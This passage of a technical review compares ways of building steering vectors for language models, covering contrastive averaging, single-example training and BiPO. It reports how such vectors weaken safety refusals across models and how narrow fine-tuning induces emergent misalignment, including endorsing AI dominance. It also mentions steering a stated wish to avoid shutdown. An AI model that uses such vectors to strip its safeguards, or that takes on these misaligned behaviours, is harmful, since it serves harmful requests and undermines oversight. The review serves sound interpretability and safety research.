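# Optimized and Unsupervised Steering Vectors Compared with Contrastive Extraction

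## How steering vectors are read off contrasting prompts

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while it generates text, to change its behaviour. For example, adding a refusal vector makes the model refuse more requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer. Unlike fine-tuning, steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is easier to undo. It also takes up no room in the prompt, as a written instruction would.

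Researchers usually obtain steering vectors by contrastive extraction. They run the model on texts that show a behaviour and texts that show its opposite, record the activations, and subtract one set from the other. Another method trains the vector's entries by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to improve a score, until the model produces the outputs the researcher wants. A third family of methods looks for vectors that change the model's computation a great deal, without specifying a behaviour in advance, and the researcher then finds out what they do. Training takes more compute than subtraction, so the question is whether it gives stronger control, control that carries over to more situations, or neither.

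### Where the vector goes

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it, and adds that update to the current token's vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 Meta model used in many early steering experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream with 4,096 entries per token.

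After the last layer, the model converts the final token's residual stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Steering changes the residual stream partway up the stack. The researcher chooses a layer and, while the model generates, replaces the activation $\mathbf{a}$ at that layer with

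$$\mathbf{a} + \lambda\,\mathbf{s}$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. A strength of 1 adds the vector at the length it had when it came out of the extraction, a strength of 3 adds three times as much, and a negative strength pushes the other way. All later layers work on the altered stream, so one addition can change everything the model computes afterwards. It can also push the stream into regions it never reached in training, which is a common explanation of why text falls apart at high strengths.

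The case for steering with a single direction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks encode many human concepts as directions. In older word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), separates a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which nearly all are. It treats the strong form as almost certainly false for language models and the weak form as well supported. If that is right, steering should work for some behaviours and fail for others.

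### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

According to Braun, Subramani and colleagues in 2022 started from random vectors and trained them by gradient descent until GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reproduced chosen sentences. In 2023, Turner and colleagues proposed activation addition, which does not train the vector. They ran the model on two opposite texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used the difference in activations as the vector. Adding this vector shifted the sentiment of the model's text and reduced toxicity.

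A vector taken from a single pair, though, reflects every difference between the two texts. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and in the words that appear near them on the web. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced later in 2023, averages over hundreds of pairs, so differences specific to any one pair tend to cancel.

The pairs are usually multiple-choice questions. One dataset concerns short-sightedness about rewards. A question in it offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week's wait, with a letter for each option. The researcher makes two copies. The positive copy ends with the letter of the ten-dollar option, the negative copy with the letter of the hundred-dollar option, and everything before that letter is identical. The model processes both copies, and the researcher records the residual stream at one chosen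 layer, at the position of the answer letter. With $x_i$ for the $i$-th question, $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ for the two answers, and $\mathbf{a}(x,y)$ for the recorded activation, the CAA vector over $N$ questions is

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{a}(x_i,y_i^+)-\mathbf{a}(x_i,y_i^-)\right].$$

The sum splits into a positive and a negative part, so $\mathbf{s}$ is also the mean of all positive activations minus the mean of all negative ones. It therefore doesn't depend on which positive prompt is paired with which negative prompt.

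Rimsky and colleagues tested CAA on seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a stated wish to avoid shutdown, in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. According to Braun, steering changed both the models' multiple-choice answers and their free text, which GPT-4 scored, and it worked best in layers near the middle of the network. Very large steering strengths made the text less fluent. Strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, by a couple of percentage points.

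The method needs little data. Braun computed vectors from random subsets of pairs for 36 behaviours and compared each with the vector from all 500 pairs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With 150 pairs, the similarity exceeded 0.95 for most behaviours. Drawing the subsets from the same 500 pairs raises the similarity somewhat, but 150 is probably the right order of magnitude for the number of pairs needed.

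### What the average optimizes

Textbook descriptions set contrastive extraction against optimization, and that is slightly misleading. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, asked in what sense the average is the right thing to compute. They begin from what a steering vector ought to do to the data, which is to shift each negative activation onto its positive partner. Write $\mathbf{h}_+$ and $\mathbf{h}_-$ for the two activations of a pair. The average miss, squared, is

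$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{v}) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_+ - \mathbf{h}_- - \mathbf{v}\rVert^2 .$$

Their theorem is that the mean difference, $\mathbb{E}(\mathbf{h}_+-\mathbf{h}_-)$, minimizes this quantity. The reason is the one that makes the mean of a list of numbers the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the difference within a pair and $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ its average over pairs. Expanding the square gives

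$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{d}-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{d}-\bar{\mathbf{d}}\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar{\mathbf{d}}-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 .$$

The spread of the pairs around their average, $\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{d}-\bar{\mathbf{d}}\rVert^2$, does not depend on $\mathbf{v}$. The remaining term is zero exactly when $\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{d}}$. So CAA solves an optimization problem whose answer can be found by subtraction, without gradient descent.

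Im and Li then compared the mean difference with three other methods on Llama 2-7B-Chat, steering at layer 13 and tuning the strength for each method. Two of the others use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most; one applies it to the differences, the other to the activations themselves. The third trains a linear classifier to tell positive activations from negative ones and uses the classifier's weights as the vector. The mean difference scored highest on all seven behaviours in the multiple-choice test. For refusal, the model gave the target answer 90% of the time with the mean difference, 80% with the classifier's vector and 64% to 66% with the principal components. For self-awareness, the mean difference reached 80% and the other methods 36% or less. For wealth seeking the margin was smaller, at 62% against 54% to 56%.

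Im and Li trained the classifier with 1,000 steps of gradient descent and it still lost, so gradient descent does not by itself produce a better steering vector. The objective matters, and all four of these recipes work from activations alone. The squared distance $\mathcal{L}$ contains no later layer, logit or generated word. The theorem shows that the mean difference is optimal for moving one cloud of activations onto another. Concluding that it also moves the model's behaviour as far as possible requires a further assumption. The paper introducing BiPO, a method that trains the vector on preferred answers, makes a related complaint about CAA. Im and Li did not test any vector trained on outputs, but other work, such as the AxBench benchmark, includes that comparison. They warn that their result depends on the quality of the pairs, and that a vector with the smallest average error can still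 be wrong for particular inputs.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A made-up case shows how large the gap between the two goals can be. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, the positive activations are (4, 1) and (6, 1), and the negative ones are (1, 0) and (3, 0). The positive mean is (5, 1) and the negative mean is (2, 0), so the mean difference is (3, 1). Both pairs also differ by exactly (3, 1), so the squared distance $\mathcal{L}$ is zero, and no vector could do better by the theorem's standard.

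Suppose that the later layers depend only on the second entry, and that the output (for example, the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour) equals twice that entry. We scale each vector to length 1 so that the comparison is fair. The mean difference has length $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$, so its unit version is about (0.95, 0.32). Adding this unit vector raises the output by $2\times 0.32\approx 0.63$. The best unit vector is (0, 1), which raises the output by 2, about three times as much.

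The researcher can increase the strength to get a larger effect, but this also increases unwanted movement. Adding the full (3, 1) raises the output by 2, as (0, 1) does, but it also moves the first entry by 3. Nothing in the toy model depends on the first entry. In a real model something probably does, and the extra movement then causes side effects, or makes the text incoherent at a strength where the behaviour has barely changed.

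The example was chosen to favor training. If the output had been three times the first entry plus the second, (3, 1) would already have been the best direction, and training could not have improved it. In a real model, how much of the mean difference has no useful effect depends on what the later layers respond to. Because those layers are not linear, the best direction for a small push may not be the best for a large one.

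### Inputs that respond weakly or in reverse

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how reliable CAA is. Earlier work had mostly reported averages, while this study looked at individual inputs. It used 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of questions, written by a language model, about an assistant's opinions, personality and attitudes to power. The experiments mainly used Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Both models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the method of measurement is still used.

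For each question, they computed the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They repeated this at seven strengths between −1.5 and +1.5 and fitted a straight line. They call the slope of that line steerability, which is how much the model's leaning towards the behaviour grows per unit of strength. A slope near zero means the vector has little effect, and a negative slope means it pushes the model away from the behaviour it is supposed to bring out.

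A good average slope can hide wide variation between inputs, which Tan and colleagues found in every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes, and on some behaviours the inputs fell into two clusters, one of which moved in the wrong direction.

Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had randomized whether the target answer was A or B, and Yes or No, so that the vector would not just encode the label. Despite this balancing, the same vector often worked better when the target answer had one label than when it had the other, and the better label differed between datasets. In other datasets, most of the variance had no known cause.

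Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still work when the prompt changes. They extracted a vector under an ordinary system prompt and applied it under a prompt with an added instruction to show or suppress the behaviour. Behaviours that steered well under the original prompt tended to steer well under the altered one (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though the effect was weaker on average. Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This relationship was weak, but it is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it does not already do. Behaviours that steered well in one model usually steered well in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

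Braun examined how the dataset affects how well steering works, using 36 datasets of the same kind on Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each vector was made from 250 pairs and tested on 500 new questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Two properties of the activations, measured before any steering, predicted which behaviours would steer well.

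One predictor of steerability is directional agreement. Braun measured the cosine similarity between each prompt pair's difference vector and the average of these vectors. Where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, the CAA vector had larger effects and fewer reversals. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. The typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The other predictor is separability. Braun projected all activations onto the line through the positive and negative means and measured the distance between the two groups relative to their spread. The groups were tight and distinct for steerable behaviours but overlapped for the others.

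These rank correlations across datasets are significant and give practitioners a simple check to run in advance, but the relationship doesn't hold in every case. In the two-dimensional example, if one pair differs by (3, 1) and another by (−3, 1), the differences agree poorly, each with a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to their average. Yet that average, (0, 1), is the best direction available.

Braun interprets the findings to mean that some behaviours have no single direction, so no constant vector can steer them reliably. For part of the evidence, Braun extracted vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions to show the behaviour, some with worked examples, and some with the answer letter already in place. The vectors pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86), none was clearly better than the others, and all tended to fail on the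 same datasets.

These data don't rule out another explanation, that a good single direction exists for the behaviours that steer poorly but averaging activations misses it. All seven recipes are mean differences, so their shared failures can't show whether such a direction exists. Braun also fitted a classifier-style projection that completely separated positive from negative activations on a poorly steerable dataset where the mean-difference line did not. This doesn't show that averaging missed a good direction, because the projection was fitted to the same 1,000 activations it separated, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost any 1,000 points can be split by some direction. Trained vectors could help distinguish the two explanations. If no good direction exists, training will fail where CAA fails, but if averaging is at fault, training should work for at least some of those behaviours.

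Nobody had run that test in this line of work. An earlier short paper with the main findings, *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), notes that it covers only one model, only multiple-choice questions and only CAA. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues expect the results to carry over to trained vectors such as BiPO's, but leave testing this to others.

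### Contrastive extraction in current work

Researchers still use contrastive extraction despite these weaknesses. Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025 as a way to monitor and control character traits, also come from contrasts. The main difference from CAA is that the activations come from responses the model writes itself, whereas CAA takes them from an answer letter at the end of a question.

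Hahm, Jin and colleagues (October 2026) followed that method on Qwen3.5-9B in *Behavioral Couplings*. They wrote five prompts that bring out a behaviour and five that bring out a contrasting one, sampled 500 responses from each group, and had another language model discard responses that did not fit their prompt. They then averaged the activations over all of each response's tokens and subtracted one group's mean from the other's. At the best layers and strengths, the vectors raised the rate of the intended behaviour to 100% in all three test cases.

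Hahm and colleagues had a different purpose, and they found that steering toward one trait can also produce an unrelated one. They first trained the model on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Steering this model with the vector for the rubber-duck style made it discourage friendships too, in up to 70% of responses. When they removed the vector's component along the direction for discouraging friendships, the model still did so in up to 60%. The same vector had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. These percentages are the highest from a search over many layers and strengths, probably with about ten questions per setting, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern held for all three characters. Two vectors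 can therefore be at right angles at the layer where they are added, yet later layers can still link their effects, and a method that examines activations at only one layer cannot detect this.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use the plain difference of means and describe it as the standard method. They extracted directions for ten behaviours, from 100 positive and 100 negative examples each, in models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma). They then mapped the directions into a common coordinate system, so that a vector averaged over several models could steer a model for which nobody had collected examples. Transferred refusal vectors raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points. Directions for the same behaviour were closely aligned across four of the families but poorly aligned with Gemma's.

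Some of their contrasts show how much unrelated information a mean difference can include. For toxicity, the positive examples are toxic internet comments and the negative ones are news articles. The resulting vector must include the difference between comments and journalism as well as the difference between toxic and harmless text, much as the vector (3, 1) includes a useless first entry. Subtraction does not separate the part that matters to the output from the rest.

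### Strength, generalization, side effects and cost

A fair comparison between subtraction and training has to cover four things. The first is strength, or how far the vector moves the behaviour. Strength depends on how the vectors are scaled, so the comparison should either fix their length, as in the two-dimensional example, or tune the scale separately for each method, as Im and Li did. It also depends on the test. A shift in the logits of two answer letters is easy to measure precisely, but most users care more about changes in the model's longer outputs.

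Generalization is how much of a vector's effect remains on prompts, tasks or models that were not used to make it. Poor generalization is a greater concern for trained vectors, because a vector fitted to particular outputs may exploit quirks of its few training examples, while an average over hundreds of pairs is less likely to do so. Side effects are unintended changes, including incoherent text, lower scores on exams such as MMLU, or a second behaviour that appears alongside the intended one. They have to be considered together with strength, because almost any vector can look strong if incoherent text is tolerated.

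The methods differ in how much data and computation they need. CAA runs the model twice per pair and computes no gradients, so 150 pairs take 300 short runs. Searching for a good layer and strength takes more runs, and Tan and colleagues tried every layer. The persona-vector recipe needs more computation than CAA, since Hahm and colleagues needed 1,000 sampled responses and a judging model for each behaviour. Training a vector on outputs takes many runs, each followed by a backward pass that computes how the score depends on the vector. Methods without labels don't need contrasting examples, but somebody has to read the model's text to find out what each vector does.

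## Vectors fitted to a single example

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) suspected that a frozen model already contains what it needs to write almost any sentence, so adding a fixed vector to its activations could make it produce a chosen one. This idea led them to vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences.

### One vector for one sentence

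They worked with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 entries per token. For a target sentence with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, they drew a random vector $\mathbf{z}$, added it to the activations at a chosen layer, and computed the probability the model gave to each token of the sentence after the tokens before it. Gradient descent then adjusted $\mathbf{z}$, and nothing else, to solve

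$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{z}} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathbf{z}).$$

To test a finished vector, they gave the model only a start-of-text marker and the vector, and had it pick the most probable token at every step. They scored the output against the target text with BLEU-4, which counts the runs of up to four words that two texts share. An identical copy scores 100. The targets were up to 128 tokens long and came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia.

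Adding the vector at every token after the attention step in layer 6 gave a score of 100, and adding it only at the first token gave 99.8. The same method scored 34 at the embedding layer, where the tokens first become vectors, and 7 just before the output. The result didn't depend much on the starting vector. For 63 of 64 book sentences, all eight random starting vectors led to perfect copies.

Perfect reconstruction proves less than it seems to, because a vector of 768 numbers can hold a whole sentence. Subramani and colleagues calculate that the vector takes up 1,536 bytes at 16 bits per number, while 128 words of seven characters take up 896. With half the entries, the vector is slightly smaller than the text, and the reconstruction score falls to 83.

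The vector might simply store the sentence. To check, the researchers also trained vectors to reproduce book sentences with the words shuffled, and strings of random tokens. The model recovered real sentences best, shuffled ones less well and random strings worst, so the vectors rely at least partly on what the model knows about English. But each vector is optimized on only one text, and a vector that reproduces that text perfectly need not have any useful effect on another.

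They used vector arithmetic to try to get something more general out of these vectors. They trained a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant-style reviews from Yelp, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This is a difference of means, like CAA, but over trained vectors instead of recorded activations. They then added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new review and generated text from the result. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths 0.5 and 1.0, but "very bland" became "very tasty" at 1.5. Changing positive reviews to negative worked less well, and high strengths often made the model repeat itself.

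A separate classifier checked whether the sentiment had flipped, and BLEU measured how much of the original text remained. On both, the method roughly matched an existing autoencoder built for the task, and it stayed competitive with only 10 reviews per class. Methods borrowed from machine translation did much better. The method also requires a separate training run for each review it edits, so it is more a way to rewrite sentences than to control a model.

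### Promoting and suppressing an answer

Dunefsky and Cohan returned to single-example training in *Investigating Generalization of One-shot LLM Steering Vectors* (2025), which also circulated under the title *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs*. The example is now a prompt with an answer, and the test is what the vector does on other prompts. (BiPO trains on many pairs of target and opposite answers instead, and MELBO on a prompt with no target answer at all.)

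To promote an answer, they minimize its negative log-probability. For a prompt $x$, a wanted answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and a vector $\mathbf{v}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_+(\mathbf{v}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log P(y_k\mid x, y_{<k};\mathbf{v}).$$

This is the objective of Subramani and colleagues with a prompt in front. To suppress an unwanted answer, the loss uses the probability of not producing each token:

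$$\mathcal{L}_-(\mathbf{v}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log\bigl(1-P(y_k\mid x, y_{<k};\mathbf{v})\bigr).$$

A token with probability 0.9 contributes 2.3 to the suppression loss, one with probability 0.5 contributes 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 contributes almost nothing, so the loss has little effect once the model is unlikely to produce the token. Mixed steering adds the two losses.

Both losses depend on the model's output, unlike the squared distance that CAA minimizes. In the two-dimensional example, where only the second entry affected the logit, gradient descent on $\mathcal{L}_+$ would move the vector only along (0, 1). With only one prompt, though, a vector could raise the probability of the answer either by moving the model towards the intended behaviour or just by making a few particular words more likely.

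*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) adapted both losses to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The goal was to stop LLaVA-v1.5 from describing objects that aren't in the picture. Without steering, 53% of its captions mentioned at least one such object.

They trained on one image. To choose it, they sampled several answers to each question in a pool and took the question whose answers varied most in quality. Two of the model's own answers served as the target and the answer to suppress. In their published example, the good caption describes two giraffes and the bad one adds an ostrich. A third term in the loss kept the vector close to an "anchor", the features of the real image minus those of an image generated from the model's own caption.

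This vector reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 53% to 29%, while the untrained anchor reduced it to 48%. Recall, the share of objects in the picture that the model mentioned, fell only from 81% to 77% with the trained vector. Training therefore improved a lot on subtraction alone, but this subtraction contrasts images and is recomputed for each one, so it isn't the same as CAA.

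Shi and colleagues also ran the training on ten randomly chosen examples. With those vectors, 25% of captions contained invented objects, about the same as the 26% for the selected example in this set of runs, but recall was 67%, against 78% for the selected example. A random example was therefore enough to prevent many of the errors, though partly by making the model mention less, and selecting the example well mainly reduced the side effects.

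Their opening evidence that vectors carry over from one image to another is weaker. A vector from one random image, applied to 500 others, lowered the share of bad captions from 53% to 51.4%, with a spread of 3.1 points, so the drop is smaller than the noise. The per-image scores are also identical to those they later give for the untrained anchor, which suggests that the comparison didn't use trained vectors.

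### What one vector can carry when the examples are many

A vector fitted to a single example can be limited by the information in that example or by the capacity of a single vector. Several groups have tested the capacity by training one vector on a whole dataset and comparing it with fine-tuning. Most used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

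In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on tasks that test for something not stated in the training data. In one task, the model learns how far "City 12345" is from various real cities and must then identify the city. In another, it learns to pick the risky option in a series of choices and must then say whether it is a risk-taker. A directly trained vector did as well as LoRA or better on every task except one with a hidden trigger, where every method failed the test.

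For the coded names, subtracting the activations on the code name from those on the real name gives a vector without training. This vector also worked well in early layers, but it had very low cosine similarity to the trained one. The two methods can therefore produce similar behaviour with different directions, so a trained vector's low similarity to the mean difference doesn't by itself show that it is better or worse.

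Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, compared a vector trained with the promotion loss to an extracted one. They used LoRA to fine-tune models to take risks, to write insecure code, or to trick a conversation partner into saying a secret word, and then asked the models about their own behaviour. The extracted vector was the main direction in which LoRA had changed the activations. For the model trained on insecure code, 85% of the answers described its behaviour correctly under LoRA, 76% under the extracted vector and 87% under the trained one. In the secret-word game, the trained vector scored 2 points higher than the extracted one for one word and 8 points higher for the other. On risk-taking, all three scored 100%. They report no error bars, so only the largest of these gaps is informative.

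Vectors from one domain had little effect in another. For example, those from the risk-taking task scored at most 22% on the insecure-code questions. This is not much of a failure, because a model that prefers gambles has no reason to describe its code as insecure.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a clearer limit on a numerical task with four integers as input. The vector had 2,048 entries and was trained on 48,000 examples. It worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed on altered ones, such as the same integers spelled out as English words. A model trained on another model's outputs did better on the altered inputs. The result may differ from the city task because Gemma already knows about London but has no existing concept for an arbitrary numerical function. This would fit Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that trained vectors generalize when they match a representation the model already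 uses for many tasks.

### Emergent misalignment

The same hypothesis suggests a risk that a vector trained on one bad answer will find a general representation of bad behaviour, if the model has one. Fine-tuning can produce a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task leads to broad bad behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the original work by Betley and colleagues, which found that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code can go on to endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny.

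Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in any of several fields, but not after good advice in the same fields. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, replicated the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models showed it more often. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping training earlier often avoided it.

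Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors trained to make a model write vulnerable code also made it give harmful responses to unrelated open-ended questions. Another group found that steering effects mostly stay within their domain. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares these findings and looks for the conditions under which a narrow vector has broad effects.

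Their vector comes from subtraction, but it contrasts two models instead of two sets of prompts. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same coding requests, without any answers. With $\mathbf{h}_{t}(x_i)$ for the activation at token $t$ of request $x_i$, which has $n_i$ tokens, the vector at a given layer is

$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\left[\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_{t}(x_i)-\mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_{t}(x_i)\right].$$

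Gradient descent shaped this vector only indirectly, through the fine-tuned model. Cao and colleagues then added it to the original model at strength 3, in two to four neighbouring layers, and tested the steered model on the harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. They counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | StrongREJECT: original / fine-tuned / steered | HEx-PHI: original / fine-tuned / steered |
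|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% / 11.5% / 18.2% | 0.3% / 21.7% / 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% / 13.4% / 19.8% | 0.0% / 26.3% / 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% / 19.8% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 28.7% / 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% / 21.7% / 57.5% | 4.3% / 32.7% / 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% / 1.9% / 11.2% | 2.7% / 6.7% / 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% / 0.6% / 20.4% | 4.3% / 8.0% / 34.0% |

The steered model gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned one in every case. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering poses the more severe risk, but the comparison is unequal because a strength of 3 triples the shift that fine-tuning made. The residual stream also carries a shift from one layer to the next, so adding the vector in several neighbouring layers applies much of the same shift several times. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, with different layers, a strength of 1 produced one harmful answer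 in 313. The rate peaked at 37% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where nearly all the text was incoherent.

Fine-tuning hardly affected Llama and Gemma, which fits the finding of Schreiber and Goldstein that most open models resist emergent misalignment. Yet the vector still worked on both. Fine-tuning may have moved these models a little in the harmful direction, too little to show in their answers until steering amplified it. Other differences between the models are hard to interpret because Cao and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen2.5 for one pass over the data and the others for three, and other settings varied as well.

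Cao and colleagues also made a vector from secure code in the same way, and it produced no harmful answers on either benchmark. This is good evidence that the content of the narrow task matters, and that not every vector made this way breaks the model's safeguards. The evidence would be stronger if the two vectors had the same length, but Cao and colleagues didn't rescale them, and fine-tuning on harmless code may simply have moved the activations less.

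A larger doubt is whether the benchmarks measure emergent misalignment. Both consist of requests for harmful help, so a high score means that the model complies. Cao and colleagues note that a misaligned model may still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to innocent questions. Their experiment does show that a vector from a narrow task can weaken refusals across many subjects. Dunefsky and Cohan's open-ended questions come closer to the original definition of emergent misalignment.

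### Breadth as generalization and as hazard

A researcher who trains a vector on one example wants it to have broad effects. When Gemma learns distances to "City 12345" and can then answer factual questions about the city, that counts as generalization. A model that learns to write insecure code and then praises extremists has arguably generalized in the same way, but to a concept the researcher did not intend. An answer with a security hole fits "write this kind of bug", "be careless" and "be malicious" equally well, and nothing in $\mathcal{L}_+$ favours the narrowest reading. Askin and colleagues cite evidence that training favours a broad reading, since narrow harmful data move a model into a general misaligned mode more easily than into misbehaviour confined to one field.

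Their own experiments, which used fine-tuning and not steering, suggest where to look for the spillover. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four kinds of task (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), and trained models on bad answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more easily to other subjects than to other tasks, so a vector trained on bad medical advice would probably affect a model's financial advice more than its summaries of medical texts. Good behaviour spread more evenly, and training on good answers from almost any single combination brought the misalignment close to zero.

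Breadth can also be a hazard when the target is harmless. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that vectors for sycophancy, short-sightedness about rewards, and conciseness all made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more likely to comply with harmful requests. Shorter answers alone seem unlikely to cause this, so the conciseness vector presumably contains more than brevity, as the difference between toxic comments and news articles contained more than toxicity.

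Removing a single direction from each vector reduced this side effect and kept or strengthened the intended effect. Removing further directions from the conciseness vector made the model no safer. This kind of correction may not always work, since it did little for the rubber-duck vector of Hahm and colleagues.

Sometimes a vector is useful because it affects more than the behavior it was built for. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 41%. An honesty vector taken from the original model lowered that rate and raised the fine-tuned model's score on an honesty test above the original model's. The vector was not built to undo bad financial advice, and it would not have helped here if it had affected only honesty in the narrow sense.

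Whether a spread is good or bad thus depends on the use, and a one-example loss contains no information about the use. The obvious fix is to add that information to the loss. According to Cao and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and found fine-tuning directions that avoid broad misalignment. A steering vector could be trained with the same penalty, computed on prompts where nothing should change. But the researcher would then have to collect those prompts, which would remove much of the appeal of training on a single example.

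## BiPO: vectors trained on pairs of target and opposite answers

Training a vector on several hundred examples instead of one specifies the intended behaviour more precisely, especially if each example pairs a wanted answer with an unwanted one. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained vectors on such pairs. They called the method Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO) and meant it to replace CAA, which they believed takes its activations from the wrong place.

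### What the model writes after the answer letter

CAA records activations at the answer letter, on the assumption that a model whose text so far ends in "A" is in the internal state associated with preferring A. Cao and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the model continue writing after the letter.

In one question from CAA's wealth-seeking dataset, someone who has found buried gold worth billions asks the model whether they should both quietly claim it (option A) or tell the authorities (option B). Cao and colleagues put the letter A after the question, added CAA's wealth-seeking vector, and had Llama 2-7B-Chat continue. Despite the A and the vector, the model argued for B, advising against claiming the gold and recommending honesty.

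Cao and colleagues conclude that activations at the answer letter may not represent the behaviour. This is plausible, since the researcher chose the letter, not the model. They saw the mismatch mostly where the supplied option was unethical, and safety training would make a chat model reject such options.

The example doesn't show that subtraction is the problem, though. A researcher could keep the subtraction and record the activations elsewhere, as the persona-vector recipe later did with responses the model writes itself. BiPO changes both the data and the objective, so if it outperforms CAA, we can't tell which change was responsible.

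### From preference training to a vector

BiPO adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a fine-tuning method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Developers often train chat models on human judgments of which of two answers is better. The older procedure first trains a reward model to predict those judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures how much each answer's probability changes compared with a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model.

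In BiPO the weights stay fixed and gradient descent changes only the vector $\mathbf{v}$. The reference model is then just the same model without the vector. Each training example has a question $q$, a full answer $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour, and a full answer $r_O$ that shows the opposite. There are no answer letters. For either answer $r$, the effect of the vector is the change in log-probability

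$$\Delta_d(r) = \log P(r\mid q;\, d\,\mathbf{v}) - \log P(r\mid q),$$

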